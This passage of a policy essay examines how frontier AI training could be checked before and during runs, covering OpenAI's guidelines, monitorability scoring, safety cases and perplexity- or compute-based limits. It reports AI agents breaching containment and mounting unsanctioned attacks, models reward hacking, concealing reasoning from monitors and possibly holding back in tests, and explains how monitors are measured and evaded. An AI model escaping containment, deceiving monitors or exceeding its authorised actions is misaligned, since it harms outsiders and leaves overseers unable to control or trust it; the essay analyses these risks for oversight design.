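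Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop a run. But OpenAI's engineers built the new system knowing what the incident had looked like, so the replay is a fairly easy test. The DNS failure in September is better evidence because nobody had arranged it. The monitoring flagged that breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI's pauses also concerned the conditions of training. Right after the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to execute code and decided case by case what could resume. It also paused RL training of its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it applied its strictest controls to all work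 with that model. Much of this work was still on hold on 18 August because the computing environments did not yet meet the new requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) notes that the changes caused significant costs and delays for frontier research.

The company halted training again after the September breach and resumed on 1 October, as Singh reports in the Reuters article *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Singh dates the breach to 2 September, but an 11-day halt that ended on 1 October fits the more common date of 20 September. On 22 October, three weeks after the company had judged its conditions good enough to resume, METR and Redwood Research said that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Outsiders evidently found weaknesses that the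 company's own review had missed or accepted.

Singh also reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. California has sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Those are allegations in a lawsuit, but they help explain why regulators became interested in what happens inside the laboratory.

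### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should document before continuing a reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* opens by referring to "any frontier reinforcement learning training run", so the requirement as worded does not cover pretraining. 卜 writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account for a Chinese financial news site, that the documentation is due before a run starts as well as before it continues.

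A model that gets a high score by exploiting a badly designed task, which researchers call reward hacking, may learn to cheat on other tasks too. OpenAI wants automated and human reviews of the training data, better-tuned graders, and agents that find and repair flawed tasks. An examiner can test the reviews before the run by planting flawed tasks among sound ones and counting how many the reviewers miss.

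According to thezvi's outline, developers should also avoid training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If a grader penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still misbehave. This requirement is one of the easiest to verify, because an examiner only has to check that the grader does not receive the reasoning.

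The guidelines also call for alignment tests, including worst-case stress tests and a check on whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. The examiner can run these on the starting checkpoint, but the results would be weak evidence about a checkpoint halfway through the run, so the developer has to repeat the tests.

For containment, OpenAI asks for several layers of protection around both the sandbox and the systems that host it. In August it had described a more exact requirement, that the compromise of one workload or supporting service must not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. An examiner can test this without a model capable of breaking in. The developer gives a testing team control of one service, and the team tries to get further. The developer must also store records of all agent activity so that nobody can alter them, which the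 examiner can test by trying to alter one.

The monitoring requirement has changed since August, when OpenAI expected its staff to pause a run if they could not rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. Under the September guidelines, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The examiner can test this by triggering an alert, telling the staff to ignore it, and seeing whether the run stops. But someone who acknowledges an alert may still misjudge it, so a standard would need a second deadline for resolving it.

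In the operational part, the training team writes its safety case, then a colleague from outside the team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. By contrast, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that the leadership can approve or reject, so these are easier to overrule than a veto by the head of safety.

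It's easy to verify that a dissent and the necessary signatures exist, but harder to verify their quality. An examiner could put a known flaw in a practice safety case and see whether the dissenter finds it, but this would not reproduce the pressure on someone who is about to delay the company's largest run. All the vetoes belong to senior managers, though thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. OpenAI tries to change the incentives by making safety cases and incident response part of the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run.

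The last part covers investigating misaligned behaviour after it occurs. Researchers should look for the cause by removing part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears (ablation), or by letting the model continue many times from the same point (resampling). Employees can apply to see the original records. OpenAI would publish the findings afterwards and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

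An examiner can rehearse an investigation on an earlier model before the new run has produced anything to investigate. The developer would have to retrieve the right checkpoint, reproduce the behaviour and list everywhere the model's output had gone. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants training systems to make this last step easy, because a misaligned model may already have produced data for other models or graded their work. thezvi would also count a blocked attempt to misbehave as an incident, which would give investigators more cases to learn from, most of which would have done little harm.

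Neither 卜 nor thezvi reports a numerical pass mark in the guidelines. The 30-minute figure in the table comes from OpenAI's August post, and the ban on live internet access comes from its November post.

| Requirement | Check before the run | Pass mark reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed data and graders | Plant flawed tasks and count the misses | No number |
| No training on written reasoning | Inspect what the grader receives | Yes or no |
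| Alignment of the model | Test the starting checkpoint only | No number |
| Layered containment | Attack it, also from inside one layer | No live internet access |
| Unalterable records | Try to alter one | Yes or no |
| Monitoring | Replay old incidents and plant new ones | "High recall", without a number |
| Automatic pause | Leave a test alert unanswered | A time limit; staff had 30 minutes in August |
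| Dissent and vetoes | Read the documents; hide a flaw in a practice case | Yes or no for their existence |
| Incident investigation | Rehearse on an earlier model | Public findings, without a deadline |

Most of the requirements can be inspected before a run, but the important ones about alignment and monitoring still need numbers. OpenAI seems to agree that somebody should supply them, since it wrote in a later post that international standards could provide "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

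### Staged reviews and monitorability

On 18 November, OpenAI described staged reviews in which evaluators judge a model and its safeguards together at each stage. During training, when the company is least sure of the model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gets more access, the company has to rely more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

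These reviews come too late for a standard that must be met before training. The first decides whether a model may move from research to internal deployment, by which point it has already been trained. Only the safety case for the RL run applies earlier. OpenAI also says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, which leaves open who decides when it doesn't. An examiner could check compliance with a rule that named the reviewers for every run, but not with one that makes review optional.

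The monitoring depends on a property of the model called monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

To measure monitorability, an evaluator needs cases in which the truth is known from another source. The evaluator can set tasks with a tempting shortcut and use the computer's logs to establish when the model took it. A monitor then reads the model's reasoning and actions, but not the logs, and tries to identify the same cases. Multiplying the share of cheating that the monitor catches by the share of honest work that it clears gives a simple overall score. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.855, while one that flags everything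 scores zero because it clears no honest work.

A pass mark would need to specify both the monitor's recall and its false-alarm rate, at levels that suit the size of the run. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at tasks and seriously misbehaves in one out of every 10,000. A monitor with 99 per cent recall would catch 99 of those 100 cases. If it also raised a false alarm on one in every 1,000 honest attempts, staff would have about 1,000 false alarms to review, which would take 500 hours at half an hour each. A developer could reduce that work by making the monitor less sensitive, so a standard shouldn't specify the false-alarm rate alone.

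If a monitor passes a test before the run, that shows it can detect known kinds of misbehaviour in the starting checkpoint, but RL then changes the model. Keeping the written reasoning away from the graders removes the most direct pressure to hide things, but a model may still learn to conceal them because doing so raises its score. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* says that, according to sources cited by Axios, some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. The sources are unnamed and the report gives no rates, so it is hard to know how common this is.

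The examiner can still make monitorability a condition of continuing. The developer would measure it before the run and at every checkpoint, and would stop if it fell below the approved level. OpenAI already evaluates monitorability during training, but says it is still developing better ways to measure it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Apollo Research, one of four outside evaluators now working with the company, will test the claim that the reasoning behind any subversion by OpenAI's models would be detectable. Apollo's findings might give a standards body a first idea of what level is achievable.

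### What governments have asked for before training

In October 2023, well before OpenAI wrote its guidelines, President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the physical and digital security that would protect them. The order did not require companies to wait for permission before training. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California's legislature went further in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. Before starting to train a model above a similar size, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its requirements resemble the conditions that OpenAI adopted two years later. The word "promptly" would have caused examiners the same trouble as it did in the draft criterion for stop drills.

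Ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the UK government (2023) encouraged developers to publish their safety policies voluntarily. Its accompanying guidance covered thresholds set in advance and readiness to pause development. The case for analysing risks early is partly practical, because a developer that does so before the final training run has less to do afterwards, when the model is ready and there is commercial pressure to release it.

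The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties that can begin before a training run ends. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that the model will reach it. Developers reserve computing power well ahead, so they may learn this early. But they can continue training without waiting for a reply.

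The Act also requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from development itself, and to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies that sign the code of practice commit to assessing risk throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at trigger points such as a given amount of training compute, and to continuing development only if they judge the risks acceptable. This resembles an approval of the conditions of training, except that the company writes the acceptance criteria and is the first to apply them. OpenAI extends its legal risk processes to internal use only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

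In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, its view of the emerging challenges for frontier developers. Later that month AISI examined an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on). If this can happen at a public testing institute, the approved conditions have to cover every place where people run the model with tools, including the examiners' own computers.

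### Amodei's November essay and Anthropic's delay

Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block a model's release. His 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended the proposal to training. According to the Associated Press (via WPXI), he wanted to stop companies from training or deploying a model that passes certain capability thresholds without "corresponding improvements" in safety and security. He also wanted risk assessments that cover internal training, mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and independent evaluators working inside the companies.

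An examiner could verify that a company had written a risk assessment before training. Judging whether safety had improved enough to "correspond" to a rise in ability would require a scale for both. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which is much easier to verify because the examiner only has to check the dates, though its value depends on what people do during that time.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presented his five elements for a law as a minimum. thezvi's main objection is to the premise. Amodei wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and societies, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that good practice and moderate caution will be enough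 for much stronger ones. The whole case for approving conditions depends on that premise. If no known safeguards suffice for a certain level of ability, there is nothing for an examiner to approve at that level.

Amodei did not go that far. He called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

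Anthropic's six-week delay put part of the idea into practice. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused it and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. He considers six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded, as Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after their stock market debut.

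The delay concerned pretraining, when a model has no tools, so the developer has less reason to worry about an escape than about theft of the weights or training methods. An examiner can test the protection against theft before the run begins. Alignment work is harder to make a condition of starting the run, because the developer will learn only later whether its improved methods worked on the new model.

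### Safety cases without a settled method

Critics doubt that safety cases can be relied on as much as OpenAI and others want. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers and researchers need to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case concerns a particular system in a particular setting. This fits an RL run poorly, because the system changes with every update and the setting changes whenever the developer adds a tool or a new kind of task. If a developer uses the format without first defining the system and its setting, the document may be well organised but does not specify what it covers.

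Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful. Their definition of development explicitly includes training and fine-tuning, so a developer would explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. They leave open how an argument should cover a model that is still changing.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) is more critical, arguing that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would then have to rely on judgement without clear principles to guide it, while the company and its investors pressed them to agree. Standards would be hard to write down, and officials could favour one company over another. Westover expects realistic attempts at this kind of pacing to result in the approval of dangerous work.

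Westover criticises a rule that blocks deployment, but some of the objections support checks on training. One is that a company with poor security can have its methods stolen before it has built anything dangerous. Another is that a rule which takes effect only near the danger point may come too late. An examiner who approves the conditions of training would review security from the start.

The complaint about method also applies to safety cases for training, though perhaps less strongly. Before releasing a model to customers, a developer has to argue that it will behave well in countless situations, but for training in a sealed cluster, the argument is that the model can't get out and that staff will notice if it tries. People can test the barriers by attacking them and the monitors by planting misbehaviour, so this argument depends less on reading the model's intentions. But the vulnerabilities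 reported in October suggest that even this narrower argument is hard to get right.

thezvi has another worry, about what thezvi calls the "enumeration pattern", presumably the habit of listing known risks and answering each in turn. OpenAI's guidelines do ask the developer to consider whether the list of remaining risks is complete. No test can establish that, although a dissent written by someone with time and expertise would help. thezvi judged the full list a big improvement on current practice, but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

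Karnofsky (2024) defends such imperfect documents in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades and that much of the risk would arrive before then. Companies should therefore adopt early versions of risk practices, notice what goes wrong and revise them, as they do with products. Critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its rules, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them, than to attack the lack of rigour.

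This is a reasonable answer to Feakins and colleagues, and it gives outsiders something to check, such as whether OpenAI changes its guidelines in response to the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found. It works less well where a single failure could be catastrophic, because nobody gets to revise the rules afterwards. It also creates a practical problem for regulators, because OpenAI expected its guidelines to change within weeks, and an examiner can't certify a run against guidelines that keep changing. A standards body would have to issue dated versions and say which one applies to a run already under way.

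The disagreement is also partly about values. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes its RL must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. He would allow RL only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. thezvi would tolerate some damage if the company could clearly afford it and paid for it, but considers damage without a known limit a different matter. Engineers can't settle this by improving the sandbox. Someone has to decide what rate of escape is acceptable, and for which kinds of model, before an examiner can say whether a cluster passes.

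### Safeguards rated for abilities that do not exist yet

Approving the conditions of training avoids forecasting only if examiners can establish C, the ability up to which the safeguards work. Establishing C is the hard part, because showing that a cluster can contain a model scoring 70 would require an attacker that scores 70. If the best model available scores 55, examiners can test the cluster only up to 55.

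Suppose they are strict and set C at 55. With g + e still at 10, no run may continue beyond a score of 45. A run that starts from the best existing model would fail at the outset, and every run meant to advance the frontier would be illegal. A developer who wants to build a stronger model therefore has to claim that its safeguards will withstand a model stronger than any that has tested them. This replaces a forecast about the model with a forecast about the safeguards, which isn't obviously easier to make.

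Supporters can reply that testers should give today's attackers an advantage. Human experts can help the model, study the sandbox's code and start from inside one of the layers, as in the containment test above. A cluster that holds against a model scoring 55 with this help will probably hold against a somewhat stronger one without it. Engineers often test structures beyond their intended load for the same reason. But nobody can currently say whether a week of access to the source code is worth 5 points of ability or 25.

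Another reply is to proceed in small steps. The developer trains the model to the limit of the approved range and pauses. Examiners then use the new checkpoint, under the existing controls, to attack a copy of the cluster. If the attack fails, they raise C a little and the run continues. OpenAI already does part of this by having teams of its strongest models attack its systems continuously. It expects models to do most security work soon, so that the defences improve along with the abilities they have to contain.

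Stepwise approval is the better of these replies, because each step extends the tested range only slightly. It still needs a reliable limit on g, the gain between two tests, and it assumes that the new checkpoint attacks the cluster as hard as it can. A checkpoint that held back would make the cluster look more secure than it is. Examiners could compare its attacks with those of human experts and other models. If it found much less than they did, examiners would have reason to distrust the result.

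A single agent's test score could also understate what a group of agents can do together. In July, for example, about 700 agents took part in one attack. A standard would have to specify how many copies may run at once, whether they can communicate and how long they may work, and require a new test whenever the developer changed any of these.

Some safeguards depend less on the model's ability than others. A more capable model still can't use a physical network connection that has been removed, but it may be better at evading filters and monitors, which have to recognise misbehaviour. An examiner could therefore approve the physical separation for a wide range of capability scores and the monitoring for a much narrower one. The run would then have to stop when the model's score left the narrower range.

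## The view that training should stop at a measured limit

Stopping a training run at a certain hacking score protects outsiders against hacking. But the model may meanwhile become unexpectedly good at something nobody tested, and the hacking score wouldn't show it. Some people therefore want developers to stop when a quantity that tracks general ability reaches a set limit, and to go further only once they have better safeguards.

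The case for this view rests on how badly people have predicted what models would learn to do. In an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities the company's models would gain at which stage of progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, says that nobody on Earth predicted it. If they are right, any list of dangerous abilities will leave out some that matter, which is a reason to use a general limit that doesn't depend on a list.

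Such a limit would also stop harmless runs, because a general measure doesn't show whether a model is getting better at medicine or at weapons. Supporters accept this because the developer can't tell in advance either.

The limit has to be set on a quantity that closely tracks a model's ability. For a check before training, an examiner also has to know that quantity early. The two main candidates are training compute and prediction error. An examiner can know training compute early, but it tracks ability loosely. Prediction error tracks ability better, but nobody can measure it until training is under way.

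### Training compute

The plan for a run fixes its total computation almost completely. For the pretraining of a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, engineers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

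Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act and well below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A model of the same size would cross the European threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens and the Californian threshold after about 41 trillion.

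An examiner can check the plan against the hardware. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about 69 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent of full speed, a plausible rate for a large run. Even at full speed, it would need 72 days to reach the Californian line of 10²⁶. If the developer has the cluster for only 70 days, the examiner knows before the run starts that it can't cross that line. The examiner has to use the right top speed, because chips work faster with less precise numbers and California counts less precise operations the same as precise ones.

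Neither law requires a developer to stop training at its threshold, and crossing California's mainly triggers transparency duties. A legislature could go further and set two thresholds, a lower one at which inspectors begin monitoring the run and a higher one that developers need permission to cross.

### What a compute limit misses

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the current acceleration in AI research, a personal view quoted by thezvi.

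A regulator could lower the limit on a schedule to compensate for gains in training efficiency. But those gains come irregularly, and a company that finds a much better method has good commercial reasons to keep it secret. A falling limit would also cover more small developers every year.

Reinforcement learning (RL) raises a different problem, because a floating-point operation (FLOP) spent on well-chosen hacking tasks may add far more hacking ability than one spent on predicting web pages. A developer can count RL compute toward the total, and California's law requires it to. Generating the model's attempts at tasks takes about two FLOP per active parameter for every token, and learning from them takes more. But once a base model (the model that pretraining produces) exceeds the compute limit, every RL run that starts from it does too, so the limit can't be used to tell a routine run from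 an alarming one.

Developers can also use computation after training has ended. A model with the same weights can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer before answering or if many copies of it work together, and neither method changes the training compute.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from text generated by a larger one, can also stay below a compute limit. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold. If a model with 500 billion parameters generated all of that text, it would use another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total would still be below the threshold. The regulator could also count the computation used to train the larger model. That would close the loophole, but anyone who slightly modified a large downloaded model would then have to count all of that model's training computation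 and might need permission to continue.

Compute is still a good way to decide which developers to examine, because a company with few chips can't pretrain a frontier model from scratch. But it is a poor way to limit a model's ability, because it measures how much computation the developer uses rather than what the model learns.

### Measuring prediction error

Pachocki's proposal is to measure how well the base model predicts text. The measure is log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text that it did not see in training:

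L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here pₖ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position k. A lower L means better predictions, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score 0.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the perplexity calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model is given "I" and assigns "really" a probability of 0.10, then assigns "like" 0.40 and "chocolate" 0.05. (The probabilities are invented.) The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average, 2.07, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 7.9. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about eight equally likely tokens.

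This can provide evidence about general ability because people can put almost any intellectual problem into words. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* credits Alan Turing with that observation and uses it to explain why training on text worked so well. A model that reliably predicts the last line of a proof has probably learned something about proofs.

### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, though companies normally keep such scores secret. The table's third column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean, e⁻ᴸ).

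| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next change | about 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between a chatbot that could hold a conversation and a model that solved previously unsolved problems in mathematics. A limit based on this measure would therefore have to be precise to the second decimal place.

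All the scores come from OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot that the company held out of training. Pachocki says he chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge progress in pretraining. He concedes that predicting code was a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. It seems an equally poor guide to hazards such as biological weapons, because the relevant knowledge isn't in a software company's files.

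Pachocki considers this urgent because AI may soon improve pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 suddenly began to produce important results. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. For now, he attributes most of the steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

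The main advantage of a limit on log-perplexity over a compute limit is that it would not become looser each time a person or an AI found a better training method. Developers have also used prediction error since before GPT-2, whereas benchmarks have to change as models become too capable for them.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The condition would be a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also wants shared rules for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range and for attacking their safety cases to be ready by the time anyone first uses such a model. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well by then.

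Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. Microsoft soon published its own score, 0.819 for a model called MAI-2 Base. Anthropic had not published a score. thezvi complained that the company says it prefers capability evaluations but has not named a specific alternative. thezvi also thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from releasing one until mid-December, because the company has just gone public.

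### OpenAI's principles of 30 November

Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into two principles, which OpenAI published under the title *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

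The first principle goes further than the previous two views. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. If so, good alignment results alone can't justify unlimited progress. They write that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question for society.

They favour measuring progress by perplexity "used alongside other evaluations", and call it their closest approximation of a model's IQ. The test for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Altman expects monitorability and alignment to be the limits on progress in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details would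 matter a lot.

Most of those details don't exist yet. PYMNTS noted that Pachocki had set neither a first limit nor a date. The November principles don't set them either, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that they don't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Written as a criterion, the proposal would look something like this:

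> No developer shall train a base model to a log-perplexity below ___ on test set ___ until monitors catch at least ___ per cent of serious misbehaviour and falsely flag at most ___ per cent of honest work.

OpenAI's post states two principles but leaves the numbers blank, so a developer could start a run of any size tomorrow without breaking either one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is accurate about what the post requires today, but a little unfair to Pachocki, who asks the industry to agree on a first number. A number from OpenAI alone would have raised suspicion that the company had chosen it to suit its own next model.

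The obvious place for a first limit is just above 0.70, so that developers would stop training before the change Pachocki expects, though he does not propose this limit. Wherever the limit is set, developers would have to demonstrate monitorability on models that had not crossed it, then argue that the monitors would still work on a model that had. Examiners face the same difficulty when they rate a cluster for models stronger than any that have attacked it.

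### Comparing scores between companies

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in his measure. The easiest to fix is that different companies' scores can't be compared directly. Every developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and log-perplexity is an average per token. For example, two models might each give the same word a total probability of 0.25. If one tokenizer cuts the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, its log-perplexity is 0.69. If the other tokenizer treats the word as a single token, the log-perplexity is 1.39. The second score is twice the first, although the models predicted the word equally well.

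Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. This divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes, so the result doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. In the example, both models need 2 bits for 10 bytes, or 0.2 bits per byte. Microsoft could compare its score directly only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Suleyman calls that access a special case.

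OpenAI's own curve may have the same problem, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Although thezvi doubts this, he does not rule it out, partly because OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data.

Someone has to choose the text on which bits per byte is measured. A model that has learned from similar code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model that has learned mostly from books. A standards body would need its own varied test set, which it would have to keep secret because developers could train on a public one. It would also have to choose how much each kind of text counts, and a different choice could move a model across the limit.

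### A better model can have a worse score

Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, as Pachocki also concedes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the score can diverge from the quality of a model's answers. They diverge partly because the score combines how often the model is right with how confident it is.

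They analyse a simple case in which a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence c, and is right a share a of the time. Its log-perplexity is then

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and always 80 per cent confident scores 0.50. One that is right 85 per cent of the time but always 99 per cent confident scores 0.70, which is worse, because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the limit were 0.60, a developer would have to stop training the less accurate model but could continue training the more accurate one.

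Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind also prove that averaging can hide failures. They had models copy long rows of zeros, some of which ended in a single 1. As the rows got longer, the models became very unlikely to copy the final 1 correctly, yet the average scores for the two kinds of row moved closer together. One wrong token among thousands hardly changes an average, however important that token is.

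These results concern small, artificial tasks and don't refute the broad pattern in OpenAI's figures. Raschka stresses that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well the two correlate. However, a limit is more sensitive to such errors than a chart of long-term progress, because a difference of 0.01 could decide whether a run may continue.

A limit would also give developers a reason to make a model look worse, whereas at present everyone wants a low log-perplexity. A developer could deliberately make the model overconfident, which would raise its log-perplexity without changing the token it ranks first, and the run could continue. An examiner could undo this particular trick by adjusting the model's confidence to minimize its log-perplexity and recording that minimum.

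### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

The most serious weakness is that log-perplexity describes only the base model. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score on OpenAI's chart, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 also have similar scores. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

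If governments in 2023 had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, it would probably have allowed GPT-5.2. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases ability without lowering perplexity at all.

He defends a limit on log-perplexity by presenting pretraining as the stage that creates a model's latent abilities, which prompting, fine-tuning and RL then bring out. The limit would therefore restrict the abilities available to later training. That aim is coherent, but nobody in 2023 knew how much later methods would eventually bring out of a model pretrained to GPT-4's level, and nobody knows this for today's base models either. A model that is safely within the limit when pretraining ends may, after two years of better RL, be well beyond what the drafters had in mind.

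OpenAI's phrase "alongside other evaluations" is therefore important. A workable standard would have to stop a developer at either the log-perplexity limit or a score on tests of the finished model, whichever came first. Those tests would have to cover particular abilities, so the standard would again depend partly on someone's list of abilities.

It is also unclear how much of the recent jump in ability came from pretraining. thezvi agrees that the mathematical results came with the model that scored 0.76, but does not accept that the lower score caused them, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall in log-perplexity came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

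### The unknown floor

No model can reach a score of 0, because some of any text is unpredictable. For example, a programmer may pick one of several equally good names for a variable, and even the most capable model could not reliably predict which. Pachocki says that nobody knows the lowest possible score for OpenAI's data.

How much each step matters depends on where the floor is. If the floor is at 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the error that a better model could still remove. If it is at 0.30, the same step removes only about an eighth. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

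An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares log-perplexity with reaction time in people. Both are related to intelligence, but equal differences in either don't represent equal differences in intelligence. Drafters therefore shouldn't space a series of limits evenly, for instance at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The later limits would have to be closer together, and eventually the gap between two of them could be smaller than the test's error. A larger test set would reduce that error, but drafters still wouldn't know how much of a difference in intelligence a further drop of 0.01 represents.

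### A stopping rule and a before-training check

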